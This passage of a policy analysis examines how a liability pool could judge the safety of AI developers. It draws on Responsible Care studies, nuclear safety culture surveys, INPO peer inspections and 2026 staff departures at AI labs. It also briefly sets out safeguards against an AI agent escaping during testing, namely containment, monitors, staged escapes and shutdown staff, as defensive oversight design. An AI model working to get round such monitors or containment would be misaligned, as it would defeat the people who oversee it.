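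Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between firms. However, that comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care made firms cleaner, but their results don't justify concluding that it made them dirtier.

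Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation in self-regulation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. In slides on the research, they note that firms must report an accident to OSHA only if it causes at least one death or three hospitalizations.

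Firms choose whether to join, so if those with dangerous plants are keener to do so, a simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed something that pushed firms to join for reasons unrelated to accidents, and they used pressure from pollution regulators. The method works only if that pressure had no other effect on accidents. This is plausible but not certain, since a firm under pressure over its emissions might replace old equipment that was also likely to explode.

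Differences in firms' incentives explain the conflicting results on accidents and pollution better than differences in method. Method cannot be the full explanation, because *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a companion study of 3,278 plants over the same years, also tried to correct for firms' choice to join. It found no reduction in pollution at members' plants, and some signs of an increase. An explosion can destroy the firm's own plant and kill its own workers, so managers have good reason to adopt useful advice on preventing one. Much of the harm from legal emissions falls on other people, and a firm can join the programme for its reputation without reducing its emissions.

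By this reasoning, a safety programme for AI developers should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its models, and worst against those that mainly hurt outsiders. A pool that makes developers pay for harm to outsiders would reduce this difference.

Membership is also an unreliable indicator because a programme can prevent accidents without making its members safer than other firms. Suppose the firms that join would otherwise have six serious accidents a year per 100 plants, while the others have two. If the programme cuts the members' accidents by two-thirds, both groups will have two, and an insurer can't use membership to tell which firms are more dangerous. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated how joining changes a firm's number of accidents, but a pool setting charges needs to know how many accidents members have.

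Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory for members in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after that date, using data from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that they could have missed a modest benefit, but a pool should not assume that a certificate distinguishes careful firms from careless ones.

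### Frameworks, grades and research at AI developers

AI developers' safety frameworks are the nearest equivalent they have to Responsible Care's codes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked for nine elements in the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
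| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for testing models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

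Three elements appear in every framework, so they cannot distinguish these companies. The rarer elements could be more informative. For example, a firm that does not try to bring out its model's full capabilities may miss a dangerous capability, and then no threshold will trigger. But these counts are based only on companies' written frameworks, so a pool would still have to find out what the companies did.

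The frameworks also differed in the dangers they covered. Google DeepMind's included misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so it had no separate category for loss of control. A pool that gave each company one point for having capability thresholds would not have shown this difference.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Inspectors will therefore learn even less from the fact that a firm has one, because careless developers must have one too. But the law also makes frameworks more useful, since inspectors can compare a firm's conduct with a text the firm is legally required to follow.

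The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, goes further and grades the developers. For the Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire. It organized the evidence under 35 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Outside experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades, then averaged the six domains with equal weight. No company got an overall grade above C+.

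Expert grades have an advantage over METR's counts because an expert can mark down a vague framework. But an equal-weighted average suits a public ranking better than a liability pool. A developer with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.3 on the usual four-point scale, or a B+, even though good information sharing does not make up for having no way to stop a dangerous model. The index also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a careful but secretive developer could get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes a lot.

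A pool might also want to reward developers for good safety research, which could prevent catastrophes at every member. Judging the quality of that research is much harder than counting papers or researchers. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than random guessing.

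Human judgment looks useful by comparison. If a judge picks the better proposal 77% of the time, each verdict multiplies the odds that the chosen proposal is better by 77/23, or about 3.3, which is close to the value of one flag from the inspector in the earlier invented example. However, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows whether the proposals experts prefer do more to prevent catastrophes. For now, a pool that wanted to judge research would do better to ask several human experts than one AI model, and should give their verdicts little weight when setting its charges.

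### A rule for choosing indicators

The evidence favors starting from the disaster and working back to the safeguards, rather than starting from whatever firms already count. A pool could choose its indicators in five steps:

1. List the main ways in which a member could cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards that should prevent each one.
2. For each safeguard, choose one indicator of whether it works and one of how quickly the firm repairs it.
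3. Estimate how many careful firms and how many careless firms would pass. Drop the indicator if the two shares are close, if only the firm itself can check the result, or if two trained inspectors would often disagree.
4. Make basic resources and procedures a condition of membership, and investigate sudden cuts or changes, but give no extra credit for large budgets or long documents.
5. Each year, compare the indicators with leaks, near misses and other small failures. Investigate any indicator that keeps improving while these get worse, and replace it if it has lost touch with the danger.

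For example, the safeguards against an agent escaping during testing are the closed test environment, the monitor that watches the agent, and the staff who can shut it down. Without waiting for a real escape, a pool could observe the share of staged escapes that the environment contains, the share that the monitor catches, the share of all test runs that the monitor covers, how long staff take to stop a test after an alarm, and how many known faults are more than 30 days old.

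The third step makes the biggest difference. If every careful firm publishes a safety framework and so do 95% of careless ones, finding a framework multiplies the odds that a firm is careful by only about 1.05. Going from even odds to 95% confidence would take 58 such independent indicators. If 80% of careful firms repair serious faults within 30 days and only 40% of careless ones do, making repairs that quickly doubles the odds that a firm is careful, and five such independent indicators would be enough.

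Five indicators will rarely be fully independent, since one good engineering manager may improve all of them, so a real pool would need more. A high total also should not hide a serious failure. If a developer has only one safeguard against a particular catastrophe and it does not work, the developer should have to repair it, however good the other indicators are.

The pass rates in step three will have to be guesses at first. The pool can make them less biased by asking several experts to write down their estimates separately, before anyone sees a member's results. If the experts cannot agree that careful firms would pass more often than careless ones, the pool should choose a different indicator.

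## Judging safety culture from outside

Procedures cannot settle every decision in advance. When a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm on June 27, 2026, the staff on call had to judge whether the test could continue. People in that position are guided partly by what they think their managers want and by what happened to the last person who stopped a test. Both are matters of safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how people in a firm act when safety conflicts with other goals. A monitor who understands a firm's safety culture can better guess how its staff will handle a situation that no checklist covers.

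The term "safety culture" comes from the international investigation of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that nuclear plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as formal procedures. American investigators had reached a similar view after Three Mile Island, blaming management more than hardware.

Nobody can inspect a culture directly, so the US nuclear industry broke it down into observable traits. In 2004 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, published a set of principles, each with several attributes. One principle is that everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety. Its attributes include clear lines of authority, and rewards and sanctions that reinforce the right behavior. An inspector can check these by finding out who has the authority to stop work and how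 managers treated the last person who used it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on conduct in control rooms in 1989. A later statement said it expected plants to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which workers can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. The NRC strengthened its checks after 2002, when the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to be badly corroded. Its 2011 policy statement encourages a good safety culture but does not require one, which Lochbaum (2014) criticized in *NRC and Safety Culture* on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists. A requirement would be hard to enforce, because there is no agreed threshold for an unhealthy culture.

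### Surveys, interviews, observation and complaints

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2009), a draft guideline from the industry's trade association, describes a standard self-assessment in which a team offers a survey to everyone at the plant, then spends a week conducting 40 to 60 interviews and about 15 observations. Half of the eight assessors work at the plant. A plant in serious trouble with the regulator gets a stricter version, with ten assessors from other companies, a behavioral scientist, and about twice as many interviews and observations over two weeks. A liability pool would need something like the stricter version, since a member that assesses itself has a financial reason to rate itself too highly.

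Anonymous surveys come first because they reach people an inspector would never meet and let them criticize their managers. The results can show that engineers in one department trust the firm's safety process much less than its executives do. At an AI developer, some safety teams may be so small that a breakdown by team and rank would identify individuals, so the pool should publish results only for larger groups. Employees who own shares may also hesitate to give answers that could raise the firm's charges. The worst limitation is that surveys measure what staff believe, and in a complacent firm everyone may sincerely believe that safety comes first.

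Structured interviews, in which assessors ask everyone the same questions, can uncover the reasons for a low score. The guideline has assessors work in pairs and usually speak to ordinary workers before managers. The team leader, not the plant, chooses whom to interview. A database scores the results as soon as administrative staff enter them, so the team can add interviews wherever a problem emerges. Questions about events, such as the last time someone delayed a launch over a test result, are the most useful because the inspector can check the answers against the firm's records. But the interviewer knows who the interviewees are, and managers can often work out who spoke, especially if the firm's own staff arrange the schedule. Managers can also coach people beforehand.

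An inspector who watches meetings and daily work can see how people behave when safety requires giving something up. At a launch meeting, the inspector could note whether a junior researcher contradicts a senior one, and whether the chair then asks for evidence or moves on. But people behave better when an inspector is in the room, and the important moments are rare. Even if the 15 observed activities were a random sample and all went well, the true share of bad ones could be as high as 18%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

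A firm's handling of complaints is harder to fake, because it leaves a trail. An inspector can pick ten complaints and check who received each one, how long the firm took to answer, who made the decision and on what evidence. The inspector should also find out whether the firm fixed the problem and what happened to the complainant's career. A good first case would be the warning about poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives months before the Hugging Face break-in.

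The firm's log of complaints is incomplete. Nuclear plants keep some sensitive complaints out of the main repair system to protect confidentiality, and a careless firm might not record them at all. An inspector can partly correct for this by asking interviewees what concerns they have raised and checking whether the log includes them. This check misses concerns that people were too frightened to raise, so the inspector still needs the anonymous survey.

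### Do culture surveys predict plant performance?

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether the results of safety culture surveys are related to how well a nuclear plant runs. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO. In the summer of 2010, INPO invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take an online survey. 48% responded, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating plants in the country. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. The final analysis used 60 statements covering nine factors, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and training.

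Morrow and colleagues then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows the correlations for nine of the measures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one. All of the measures count problems, so a negative number means sites with better survey scores had fewer of them.

| Measure of plant performance | 2010 | 2011 |
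|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the NRC by people at the site | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that point to a broader weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concern spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
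| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Rate of worker injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Six of the 11 correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011, far more than chance would normally produce. Of the 11 measures, only the injury rate had no significant link to the overall score in either year. This is consistent with Texas City, where injuries were a poor guide to the danger of an explosion.

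The significant correlations are modest, with survey scores accounting for between 7% and about 20% of the differences between sites. Given a correlation of −0.27, the plant with the better score in a randomly chosen pair would have fewer emergency shutdowns the following year about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate assumes that scores and shutdowns both follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of shutdowns. With just 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.02 to −0.49. A pool could look more closely at a member with a poor score, but setting charges by the score alone would be unfair.

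The correlations also don't prove that a better culture makes a plant safer. Poor performance could instead lead to worse survey answers, since staff may be gloomier after several shutdowns and a critical inspection. Nearly half of 2010 had passed before the survey began, so some of that year's problems may have come first. A third factor, such as a wealthy owner who pays for new equipment and good training, could improve both culture and performance. The 2011 results don't settle which explanation is right, because a plant that ran badly in 2010 may have continued to run badly. Addressing this would require surveying the same plants repeatedly to see whether changes in culture come before changes in performance.

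Some of the measures also overlap with what the survey was meant to capture, because NRC inspectors are partly judging a plant's culture when they link a finding to a broader weakness. The shutdowns and impurities are more independent, but they are minor problems, and no site in the study had a meltdown. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and that the results may not apply to other industries.

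The study is still useful to someone designing a survey for AI developers. The researchers learned little from statements about the respondent's own sense of responsibility, because almost everyone strongly agreed with them (the average was 6.54 out of 7). Statements about whether colleagues promptly report problems, part of a factor called "questioning attitude", were much more informative. Sites that scored poorly on this factor tended to have more complaints to the NRC in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. Workers may go to the regulator when they lose confidence that their own plant will act.

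### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

Outsiders have mostly had to judge AI developers' cultures from events that reached the press. For example, on October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told reporters that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

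The three responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" and called them a response to a breach of trust, but did not publish details.

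The public facts fit either account, because a well-run company has to protect secrets and a company that wanted to silence critics could use a secrecy policy to do it. An inspector with access to the files could learn more by reading the policy and the messages to METR, and by checking how OpenAI had treated employees who broke the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers also feared that the company's statements had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. A pool that had surveyed staff on their willingness to raise concerns before the dismissals could test this by repeating the survey afterwards, without deciding who was right.

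Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal post that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

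Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes Coxon's warning more likely to be sincere, but it isn't evidence that the warning is right. The warning also contained little about Anthropic's current conduct. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon reported not having seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future.

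David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more informative about how a developer works from day to day. Robinson spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that the company's culture was broken and that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. Robinson wanted AI developers to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

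An inspector could check Robinson's charge. For each of the 12 launches, OpenAI's records should show how many days passed between the last safety result and the release, how many tests were unfinished, and whether a bad result delayed the date. If the company regularly postponed launches to finish its tests, Robinson's charge would look much weaker.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Whether employees tell an inspector the truth depends partly on how the firm can punish them for it. Federal law protects American nuclear workers from retaliation for raising safety concerns, and the NRC can penalize a plant that retaliates.

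California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives AI developers' employees a narrower protection. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the firm with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the firm has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

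The law leaves important gaps for a monitor. It may not cover a researcher who trains models but has no safety duties, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect reports of illegal conduct. Its list of recipients also omits journalists, private evaluators such as METR, and the public. A liability pool could partly close these gaps by admitting only members that promise not to punish anyone for speaking to its inspectors.

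The same law requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These updates should give an inspector a dated record of how the firm handled each concern.

### What departures and dissent show

A firm with more public critics doesn't necessarily have a worse safety culture, because employees may speak more freely at a firm that tolerates dissent. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 employees. At the careful one, ten people have serious worries about safety and half of them are willing to voice these in public. At the careless one, 40 people have serious worries but only one in ten is willing to do so. Outsiders will hear five critics of the careful firm and four of the careless one. An anonymous survey would find serious worries among 1% of staff at the careful firm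 and 4% at the careless one, provided that employees at the careless firm trusted it to be anonymous.

In the nuclear study, plants with more complaints to the regulator tended to have worse survey scores. The same pattern may not hold for AI developers. All nuclear workers have the same regulator and the same federal protection, so fear of speaking up probably varies less between plants than between AI developers. Complaints to a regulator also differ from posts on social media. If every developer's employees had an equally safe way to contact the pool, the number of complaints would become a better guide.

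Hubinger was not alone in answering Coxon publicly. Two current Anthropic employees posted in agreement, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). This is some evidence that staff there felt able to criticize the company's position, but not that the company acts on criticism. Hubinger's statement that there was no plan yet was also bad news about safety. Silence at a rival would be harder to interpret, because its staff might be content or afraid, or the people most likely to object might already have left.

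A monitor should pay more attention to what critics allege than to how many critics there are. If someone gives a first-hand account of a skipped test, the monitor should inspect immediately. If several people leave one safety team in a short time, it should hold confidential interviews, including with those who left. The pool should not raise a member's charge just because someone resigned in public, since that would give every member a reason to keep its critics quiet.

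## How nuclear operators inspect one another

For more than four decades, American nuclear operators have sent inspectors into one another's plants, rated what they found and pressed the worst performers to improve. A liability pool of AI developers would have to learn to do the same. The operators work through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and shortly after a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards.

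Every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined INPO, and all were still members at the time of its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The board consists mainly of chief executives from member companies. Taylor and Wolak explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012) that the founders first wanted outsiders on the board but gave up the idea because the industry might not have accepted their authority.

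### One evaluation from start to finish

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with teams of about 20 people. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The borrowed inspectors knew from experience how a plant runs, and they took good ideas back to their own companies. According to INPO, some evaluators also came from the host company, so companies had a small part in evaluating their own plants.

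An evaluation took five or six weeks. The team spent the first two studying data the plant had sent in advance, and the next two at the plant. There it watched people at work in operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. It also watched operators in a control-room simulator, where it could see how a crew handled events that might never occur during a visit. When the timing allowed, it observed a startup, a shutdown or a refueling.

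The team compared what it saw with INPO's "performance objectives", broad descriptions of excellent performance that often go beyond what the law requires. It did not use a checklist, because INPO thinks checklists encourage superficial compliance. The team also judged matters that no single department controls, such as safety culture and whether the plant learned from its mistakes.

At an exit meeting, the company's chief executive heard the findings in person and received a numerical rating of the plant. The team could also pass on hunches about problems that had not yet affected performance. The written report listed strengths and areas for improvement. The company answered with specific corrective actions, and the next team checked whether these had worked.

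INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Joseph Rees read dozens of them for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. He concluded, in a passage that Taylor and Wolak quote, that INPO was softening its criticism because chief executives were nervous about the risks of such reports. INPO then sent each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, later testified that the change had made discussions of problems more candid.

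The ratings reach more people than the reports do. At an annual conference, INPO's president privately shows the member companies' chief executives the rating of every site. An executive with a poorly rated plant has to explain what the company is doing about it. One chief executive described the method to Rees as "management by embarrassment". At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with the top rating. This arrangement lets inspectors be blunt in private, while the people best able to put pressure on a poor performer still know who it is. A liability pool could do the same.

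If a plant keeps performing badly, INPO can set up a special board to oversee its recovery, then take the matter to the company's chief executive, and then to its directors. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to obtain. As of 2007, it had never done so.

INPO's inspections are expensive. It pays industry salaries to attract inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Its 2010 budget, which also covered training and technical help, was $99 million, or $1.5 million per site. An average site now pays about that much for its primary liability insurance.

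### What the ratings mean

INPO began rating overall performance in 1983 and later adopted a scale from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin is substantially reduced. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. According to the oil spill commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but in its first 15 years it persuaded several companies to shut down plants or delay starting them, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported in 2010.

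INPO raised its standards over the years, yet the number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed about the same, so a plant rated 2 in 2007 was probably better than one rated 2 in 1987. The ratings are useful for comparing plants in the same year, which insurers need to do to set relative prices. They are much less useful for judging whether the whole industry has become safe enough.

By January 2026, INPO was also monitoring plants continuously and sorting them into four categories, according to Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. Just under 70% of the stations it oversees, including some abroad, were in the category for plants that need the least attention. INPO wants to raise this to 90% by 2030. That would be good for safety, but an insurer would then learn little from knowing that a plant was in that category.

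### How findings reach the insurers

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the operators own, insures them against their own losses, such as plant damage, decontamination and lost power production. Its staff visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the ratings, but cannot take copies. Sites with the best ratings pay lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried.

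The oil spill commission concluded that operators have a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations. The threat of losing insurance probably contributes more to this incentive than the discount does. Operators buy more than ten times as much insurance for their own property and business as for harm to the public, according to Earth Track's *Liability reform and oil spills*, a critique of the Price-Anderson system.

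American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, rates plants mainly on its underwriters' judgment because it has too few claims to calculate premiums from past losses, according to a draft report to Congress attached to Hanson (2021), *Response Sheet*. The underwriters consider each reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most because they affect how much damage an accident could do. The operating history includes releases of radioactive material, abnormal events and the plant's record with the regulator.

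According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), American Nuclear Insurers adjusted premiums for safety by giving each reactor an "Engineering Rating Factor" once it had run for two years. This could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. On an average premium of $800,000, the best-rated plant would pay $640,000 and the worst-rated $1.04 million, a difference of $400,000 a year.

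That is a small sum for a nuclear operator. Taylor and Wolak put wholesale electricity prices around 2012 at $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour and a nuclear plant's running costs at about $15. At the lower price, an 850-megawatt reactor loses about $714,000 for each day it is shut down. Even after adjusting for inflation, the difference in annual premiums between the best and worst ratings was only about as much as the reactor would lose in one day.

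In 2019, American Nuclear Insurers passed 27.1% of its exposure under each policy to NEIL, or about $122 million of a $450 million policy. Operators therefore share some of the cost of one another's accidents even before anyone owes a retrospective premium. They also share the savings when claims are low. American Nuclear Insurers puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and refunds part of it ten years later if the industry has had few claims. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of what operators had paid into the reserve in 2008.

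### Did inspection make plants safer?

American plants began to run better. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO reports that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

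US reactors have also not had another meltdown since Three Mile Island. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years in that time, more than enough to reject the insurers' 1970s estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. But this does not show that INPO prevented another meltdown.

In Rees's explanation, the accident made operators see that they shared a fate. Before it, each company had operated in isolation. Afterwards Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Taylor and Wolak agree that INPO was a major factor and, like Ellis, stress the personal involvement of chief executives. They also cite research showing that unplanned outages became less likely after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. Peer pressure on the worst performers would produce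 that pattern, but so would stricter regulation, and some plants with unusually bad records would have improved anyway because those records were partly due to chance.

The strongest sign of INPO's own influence comes from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted. INPO sent more inspectors, and its president wrote to the company's chief executive and met privately with the company's leaders, but the next evaluation still found many problems. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. The company proposed a recovery plan, but a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top managers lost their jobs. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant improved.

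INPO's criticism helped bring about both the shutdown and the change of management at Peach Bottom. But more than three years of inspections, letters and meetings were not enough on their own, and the company gave way only after the regulator closed the plant.

For the industry as a whole, several other changes happened at about the same time:

- The NRC tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island.
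- Experienced companies took over more plants. The number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 in 2012.
- Some states began to reward companies for keeping their reactors running. In 1988, for example, California fixed the price of power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs.
- Many plants later sold their power in open markets, where they could earn large profits whenever they were running.

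Taylor and Wolak discuss most of these but do not estimate how much each contributed. Such an estimate would be hard to make because every American operator joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. The average plant's output was also rising before INPO existed, from less than half of the maximum in the early 1970s to about 60% in 1980.

Output is an imperfect measure of safety. A plant with broken equipment cannot run for long, so reliability and safety often improve together. But they conflict when a company has to decide whether to stop a profitable reactor to look for a problem that might not exist. Taylor and Wolak warn that high electricity prices could tempt the owner of an old plant to keep running it when the owner should shut it down.

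The evidence that shared liability motivated the inspections is weaker still. Earth Track calls the theory interesting but "far from proven", and argues that near misses since Three Mile Island show that any self-policing is not very robust. The amounts at stake support this doubt. In 1987, eight years after the founding of INPO, an operator could owe a retrospective premium of at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at another company's plant. Dubin and Rothwell estimated that an operator with an accident of its own would lose about $100 million a year buying replacement power. Operators had much more to fear from the public and the government turning against nuclear power than from the premium.

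Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, presents evidence that insurance premiums are related to measures of nuclear safety. But we would expect this if insurers charged safer plants less, even if the premiums didn't change anyone's behavior.

INPO probably made plants safer, mainly by spreading good practice and making it harder for chief executives to ignore a bad plant. Its history offers little support for the claim that a shared bill alone would make firms start inspecting one another.

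### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through 165 millimeters of carbon steel, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Only a stainless steel lining about 6 millimeters thick still contained the reactor's high-pressure water. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

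NRC investigators found that there had been signs of the corrosion since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to recognize it. The plant had a programme for controlling boric acid, but its staff had not properly cleaned the deposits off the lid, a failure that an inspector would have missed by checking only that the programme existed.

The regulator failed too. NRC staff wanted to order the plant to shut down so that FirstEnergy could look for cracked tubes. The company objected that the plant could run safely until its planned refueling at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, according to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group that opposes nuclear power. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the agency's largest fine, and the company paid another $28 million under a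 settlement.

INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams should have visited Davis-Besse about twice between 1998 and the discovery of the corrosion. Because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, outsiders cannot readily check whether those teams missed the corrosion or reported it to a company that did nothing. The difference matters to anyone copying the system, because the first failure would call for better inspection methods and the second for giving INPO more power. A liability pool could avoid this uncertainty by agreeing in advance to release its past evaluations of any member that has a serious near miss. Inspectors might then write more cautiously, so the pool should release evaluations only in rare cases.

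The inspectors may also have shared the plant's assumptions. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the discovery surprised the NRC and the industry, since only two similar cases had occurred, both in 1987. A task force concluded that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. Spreading such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. Inspectors from other nuclear plants know what to look for, but they will probably overlook problems that the whole industry considers unlikely. A team of AI researchers borrowed from other developers would have the same weakness, so it should include some people from outside the field.

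INPO later called Davis-Besse a defining moment. It told every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, to assess its safety culture periodically, and to investigate abnormal conditions that nobody could readily explain. In 2003 INPO began special inspections for similar leaks and corrosion.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil spill commission recommended that oil companies set up a body like INPO. It warned them not to copy INPO exactly, because the companies were more varied than nuclear operators, kept changing their technology and had more secrets to protect. AI developers differ from nuclear operators in some of the same ways.

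| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few places to inspect | 66 sites in 2010 | Holds: only a few companies |
| Similar technology | A small number of reactor designs that change slowly | Partly holds: similar methods, but new models every few months |
| Mature standards | Detailed objectives, revised over decades | Does not hold yet: safety frameworks differ and are often vague |
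| Little competition | Mostly local monopolies when INPO began | Does not hold: direct rivals with valuable secrets |
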